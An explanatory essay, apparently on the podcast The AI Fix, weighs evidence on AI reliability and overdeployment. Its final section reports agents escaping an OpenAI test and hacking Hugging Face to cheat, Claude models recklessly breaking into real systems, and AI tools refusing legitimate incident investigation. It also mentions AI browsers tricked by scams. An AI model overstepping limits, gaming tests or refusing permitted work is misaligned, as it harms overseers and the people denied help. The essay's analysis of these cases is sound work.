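The same episode listed several smaller mishaps, including three Waymo taxis that blocked a street after a standoff with each other, and another that had a man in its boot when it arrived to collect a customer's daughter. Earlier episodes covered Waymos that honked at each other through the night (12) and a passenger trapped inside one (33).

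The AI Fix also covered Waymo's safety data, which give a more favourable picture of the company than these stories do. The summary of episode 70 states that Waymo's cars "save lives". The figures available at the time covered about 96 million driverless miles, up to June 2025. Waymo calculated that its cars had 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 80% fewer causing any injury, than human drivers in the same areas. In an earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025), Waymo's Kristofer Kusano and colleagues found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

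Waymo did these calculations itself, which is a reason for caution. But it can't easily hide a crash, because American regulators require it to report crashes, and they publish the reports. The human crash rate is harder to get right. It comes from police records, which miss many minor accidents, so the researchers had to estimate the missing ones. It also includes drunk and exhausted drivers. Waymo had also done most of its driving in cities with mild weather.

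Deaths are too rare for firm conclusions. In the United States, someone dies in a crash about once every 80 million miles, so an average human driver would be expected to cause about one death over Waymo's whole distance. The injury figures are based on far more cases, and the 80% gap is too large for any of these problems to explain. On the roads it had driven, Waymo was very probably safer than the average human driver.

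Most of the mishaps in the Christmas special would not appear in these figures at all. The comparison counts injuries to people, so it leaves out a dead cat, and a taxi that stops in the middle of a parade has a perfect score. It also describes ordinary traffic, in which nobody is trying to fool the car. Episode 70 linked to researchers who had done so by putting mirrors on traffic cones. (The episode's summary pins this on Waymo, but the linked headline mentions only "a self-driving car".)

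## Do these failures show that AI is unreliable and deployed too widely?

Waymo counts the miles its cars drive, so anyone can compare their crash rate with that of human drivers. Hardly any other failure discussed on The AI Fix comes with a similar count of how often the system was used, which makes it hard to judge from the show how reliable AI is.

Whether AI is unreliable is also a separate question from whether it is deployed too widely, because the acceptable error rate depends on the task. An error rate of one in five may be fine for suggesting headlines, but even one in a thousand may be too risky for prescribing drugs.

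### Cluley's own words

In November 2023, shortly before ChatGPT's first birthday, Theriault asked Cluley in the Smashing Security episode *Hacking for chimp change, and AI chatbot birthday* what people would one day remember as the big problem with chatbots. Cluley answered that they talk nonsense, and said, "They're not reliable. They're not trustworthy." He added that he could quite easily live without one. He also offered an excuse for them, saying that most answers to programming questions on web forums are wrong too, and that chatbots learn from an internet "full of nonsense".

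He was talking about the chatbots of 2023. He doesn't seem to have made an equally general statement about whether AI is deployed too widely. The closest is his advice at the end of the Replit story, in the special that Smashing Security ran in August 2025, to keep AI coders "well away from live systems" until you are sure their code is safe, and perhaps not to let an agent decide what gets released. That advice applies only to software development. The broader claim that companies and governments use AI in too many places is an inference from the stories he chose.

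It is reasonable to infer that Cluley thinks so, because several of his segments are about AI getting authority over something important. In episode 77 of The AI Fix he wondered whether AI should be allowed to decide if we live or die, and in episode 81 he looked at deepfake teachers who were already marking children's homework. But he could find these subjects alarming, or just funny, without having a view of the whole industry.

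### The people behind the AI

Cluley's first argument on the show, that AI doesn't exist, went further than the charges that it is unreliable and deployed too widely. In *AI doesn't exist*, his notes for the first episode mention "Wizard of Oz style sleight of hand by Amazon". This referred to Just Walk Out, which uses cameras and shelf sensors to work out what shoppers have taken, so that they can leave without stopping at a till.

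The Information, a technology news site, reported that about 1,000 people in India helped run Amazon's Just Walk Out checkout system, and that they had to review some 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022, compared with Amazon's target of 50. The figures spread widely in April 2024, when Amazon said it was removing the system from its larger American grocery shops. Amazon disputed them, saying the staff mostly labelled video to train the software and checked only a small minority of visits.

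If The Information's report was right, Amazon opened shops to the public with a system that was far from ready to work alone, which is a good example of overdeployment. Customers may not have suffered much, since the reviewers were there to correct their bills. Whether or not the report was right, the shops had some AI for people to correct, so the episode's title is exaggerated.

The shopping app in episode 47 is closer to a real Wizard of Oz. Nate, founded in 2018, promised that its AI could buy a product from any online shop with one click, and it raised $38 million in a single funding round in 2021, according to Finextra's *Nate founder charged with fraud over AI shopping app*. Workers in Romania and the Philippines placed the orders by hand, according to the charges reported by Morris (2025) in *The Justice Department has indicted the former CEO of a shopping app*. American prosecutors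 say the automation rate was effectively zero. Nate ran out of money and had to sell its assets. An indictment doesn't prove the charges against its founder, Albert Saniger.

The Nate case is poor evidence that AI makes mistakes, because prosecutors say the AI wasn't doing the work. It is better evidence of overselling, which was also the problem with Tesla's remotely controlled robots.

Episode 77 featured the founder of a billion-dollar AI company admitting that his first "AI" was two men on a Zoom call. He went on to build a successful business, so the early fake is very weak evidence about his later product.

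### Excel's Copilot and AI browsers

In episode 65 of The AI Fix, Cluley explained why Microsoft didn't want people to use Excel's new COPILOT function for any calculation meant to be, in the show's words, "useful, accurate, reproducible, or relied on for anything important". A user types a request into a cell in ordinary English, such as "sort these customer comments into praise and complaints", and a language model fills in the answer.

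The joke is mostly fair. Microsoft told users on its help page to avoid the function for numerical calculations and for any task that needs accuracy or reproducibility. Unlike an ordinary formula, a language model may not give the same answer every time, and the spreadsheet doesn't mark which answers are wrong.

Microsoft's admission is very strong evidence of unreliability, because Microsoft sells the product. It is mixed evidence that AI is deployed too widely. Microsoft gave clear advice, and sorting comments is a sensible use. But it put the function in a program that people use mainly because they trust its arithmetic, and most of them will never open the help page. The episode's links also include an article about a human mistake, a misplaced decimal point that nearly ruined Spain's newest submarines.

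AI browsers raise a different problem because they include an agent that can click, fill in forms and pay on the user's behalf. In episode 67, Cluley compared such agents to "your most credulous distant relative", and the hosts linked to a security test whose title described the agents' performance as "They Clicked, They Paid, They Failed". In episode 74, *AGI, LLM brain rot, and how to scam an AI browser*, Cluley raised the question of trusting one with a credit card. That episode's links included a report that Perplexity's Comet browser had been tricked into buying fake goods.

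The missing failure rate matters much less for scams that target AI browsers. A thief can set up a hundred fake shops and needs only one sale, and a trick that works on one copy of a browser will probably work on many others. So a single demonstration is stronger evidence against an AI browser than a single hallucination is against a chatbot. Cluley has spent his career on this kind of problem, and his doubts about AI browsers are among his best supported.

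### Do 95% of company AI projects fail?

Episode 72 has the show's broadest evidence that AI is deployed too widely. Cluley said that companies' earnings calls about AI are "full of sunshine" but their filings to the SEC, the American markets regulator, are "full of dread", "while 95% of AI pilots flop".

Companies do sound more positive about AI in earnings calls than in their filings. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72% of the companies in the S&P 500 share index reported a material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. But neither the calls nor the filings measure whether the AI works, because executives use the calls to please investors, and lawyers list every risk they can think of in the filings so that nobody can later sue the company for hiding one.

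The 95% comes from *The GenAI Divide: State of AI in Business 2025*, a report by the NANDA project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences. They counted a specialised AI tool as a success only if users or executives said it had made a marked and lasting difference to productivity or profit.

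The report gives the share of organisations that reached each stage:

| Type of AI tool | Looked into it | Ran a pilot | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised business tools | 60% | 20% | 5% |
| General chatbots such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% |

Only 20% of the organisations had piloted a specialised tool, and 5% had succeeded with one, so a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded. With general chatbots, four out of five succeeded, although the report found that these mostly helped individual workers and did little for company profits. The claim that "95% of AI pilots flop" is therefore wrong on the report's own numbers. Many people besides the hosts repeated it, and the report's summary contributed to the error by applying the 5% to pilots.

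The figures also warrant caution because the sample is small and they rest on interviews rather than company accounts. The researchers themselves called them only "directionally accurate". They looked for results about six months after a pilot, which is early to judge a change in how a large firm works. NANDA also develops technology for connecting AI agents, and the report recommends agents of that sort as the remedy. Finally, the report attributes most of the failures to tools that didn't learn from feedback or fit the way people worked, which can happen even when a tool's answers are correct.

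Better surveys from 2026 found a similar but less dramatic pattern. In PwC's *29th Global CEO Survey* (2026), 56% of about 4,450 chief executives had seen neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI, and 12% had seen both. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

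These are executives' impressions of a period before the much stronger models of 2026, but they do suggest that spending on AI up to then had far exceeded the returns. It is less clear whether this counts as overdeployment. The executives in the second survey used AI for an average of only an hour and a half a week, and many of these firms may have seen no benefit because they had barely started using it.

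Episode 53 of the show also linked to *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), in which Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard followed 25,000 Danish workers in jobs that chatbots ought to change. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time on average, with no measurable effect on pay or hours. Episode 84's estimate that employees lose a week and a half a year to correcting AI output also comes to roughly 3% of a working year. The two figures come from different people, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but the comparison shows why wasted hours mean little unless they are weighed against the time saved.

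### How often do models get things wrong?

Suppose a chatbot answers a billion questions a day and makes a serious mistake in one out of every million. At eight items an episode, one day's 1,000 serious mistakes would fill more than two years of The AI Fix. The show would sound the same if the chatbot made a serious mistake in one answer out of ten.

Success stories have the same defect. In episode 40, Cluley told what the summary calls the incredible story of a woman whose life ChatGPT saved by telling her to go to the emergency room. That story balances the one about the man who ended up in hospital after taking ChatGPT's advice on seasoning, but two cases can't show how often the advice helps or harms people. Ordinary advice, such as to rest and drink plenty of water, rarely gets reported.

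General impressions aren't much better. In episode 67 Stockley argued that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was better than people thought, and he linked to an article claiming it was a great leap forward that nobody had noticed. That is quite plausible, because OpenAI had released several incremental improvements since GPT-4, and users compared GPT-5 with the latest of those rather than with GPT-4.

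Measuring a failure rate requires a test with a fixed set of questions, and even then the rate is easy to misread. In the 2023 conversation about chatbots, Theriault described a test by the company Vectara in which models had to summarise short news articles. One of Google's models had a hallucination rate of 27%, meaning that 27% of its summaries contained something that wasn't in the article, though the rest of such a summary could be accurate. Theriault took the figure to mean that about three words in every ten were gibberish.

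The firm Artificial Analysis published more recent figures in autumn 2026, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. On its AA-Omniscience test, which asks for facts, the "hallucination rate" was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

This does not mean that 59% of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers were false. Artificial Analysis leaves out every question that a model got right. It takes only the rest and asks how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know:

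hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions declined)

Suppose one model gets 80 of 100 questions right and has a rate of 59%, so it gives about 12 wrong answers and declines 8 questions. Another gets only 40 right but has a rate of 11%, so it gives about 7 wrong answers and declines 53. The second model misleads people less often but is far less useful.

OpenAI, the employer of Kalai and colleagues, compared two of its models in 2025. By the same formula, o4-mini would score 99% and gpt-5-thinking-mini 33%. That was a different test, so the numbers don't show a trend. But leading models in autumn 2026 ranged from 4% to 59%, which supports one of Kalai's points, that bluffing depends partly on how developers train a model and isn't a fixed property of the technology. "AI is unreliable" is therefore too broad a claim, because some of these models were much better than others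 at admitting ignorance.

### Brilliant and unreliable at once

The same kind of system produced some of the year's most important mathematics. The Decoder reported that in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem about points in a plane, and that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long certain logic puzzles must take to solve, which much of computer science had relied on. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that a computer had checked the accompanying proof line by line. The Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem, followed in November.

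Part of the reason a technology can do this and still make up facts is that a proof can be tested. A mathematician can throw away ninety-nine bad attempts and keep the one that passes, so a model that is often wrong can still be very useful. But if a model makes up a stranger's birthday, logic won't reveal the error, and someone has to find a record.

Cluley has covered both a success and a failure of AI in his own field. In episode 57, he reported that an AI had topped a US ranking of bug bounty hunters, who find security flaws for rewards. By episode 85, a flood of worthless AI-generated reports had forced cURL to close its bounty scheme. XBOW, the company behind the top-ranked AI, ran automatic checks to confirm that a flaw was real before reporting it, whereas the people who flooded cURL left that checking to its volunteers.

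The hosts' choice of tool could also decide the result. In episode 55, Cluley described how ChatGPT had lost at chess to a 1979 Atari game running on a one-megahertz processor. The episode's links list that story next to an article about AlphaZero, a program built for board games that became the strongest chess player in the world four hours after learning the rules. ChatGPT is a poor choice for winning at chess, so its defeat is a warning about using a general chatbot for everything and has little bearing on whether AI can play chess.

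### The agents that broke out of their tests

In July 2026, AI agents escaped a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because it might hold the answers to the test. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had turned off their usual safeguards. The test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet.

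The AI Fix usually covers programs that fail at their jobs. This incident was nearly the reverse, but Cluley still handled it much as he had handled earlier failures, by asking what the company had done. "This wasn't the fault of the AIs," Cluley (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's AI "goes rogue" and hacks Hugging Face*. He held OpenAI accountable for failing to isolate its test, and advised anyone running a similar one to physically disconnect it from the outside world. In the same article he called advanced models "remarkably capable" of finding ways to attack real systems, a view far from "AI doesn't exist".

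Others objected to the headlines about rogue machines. An expert quoted by Scientific American said the agent had done what it was asked, adding, "Its way out of it was to cheat, basically." On PBS, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, called the rogue-AI account the wrong story and a distraction from the real problem.

They are right to hold OpenAI responsible for the break-in, because a company can be held to account and a model can't. But blaming OpenAI doesn't settle whether the agents also behaved badly. Cheating on a test by breaking into another company is bad behaviour, even if someone failed to prevent it.

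Anthropic found both kinds of fault in its own incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that everything around them was simulated, but a human configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had also dismissed evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

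The agents were unreliable in the sense that nobody could rely on them to stay within limits, but they were good enough at the task. More skill would have prevented most of the failures on the show, but it makes this fault more dangerous. "Deployed too widely" fits less well, because these were tests and one of the models at OpenAI hadn't been released. The old security complaint about access applies here as it did in Cluley's earlier stories. Replit's agent could reach a live database, and these agents could reach the internet, when neither needed to.

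The Hugging Face affair did include one failure of the older kind. Cluley reported that when the company's staff tried to investigate the attack with commercial AI tools, the tools refused to help because their safety filters misclassified the evidence as dangerous. The staff had to switch to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model they could run on their own machines.
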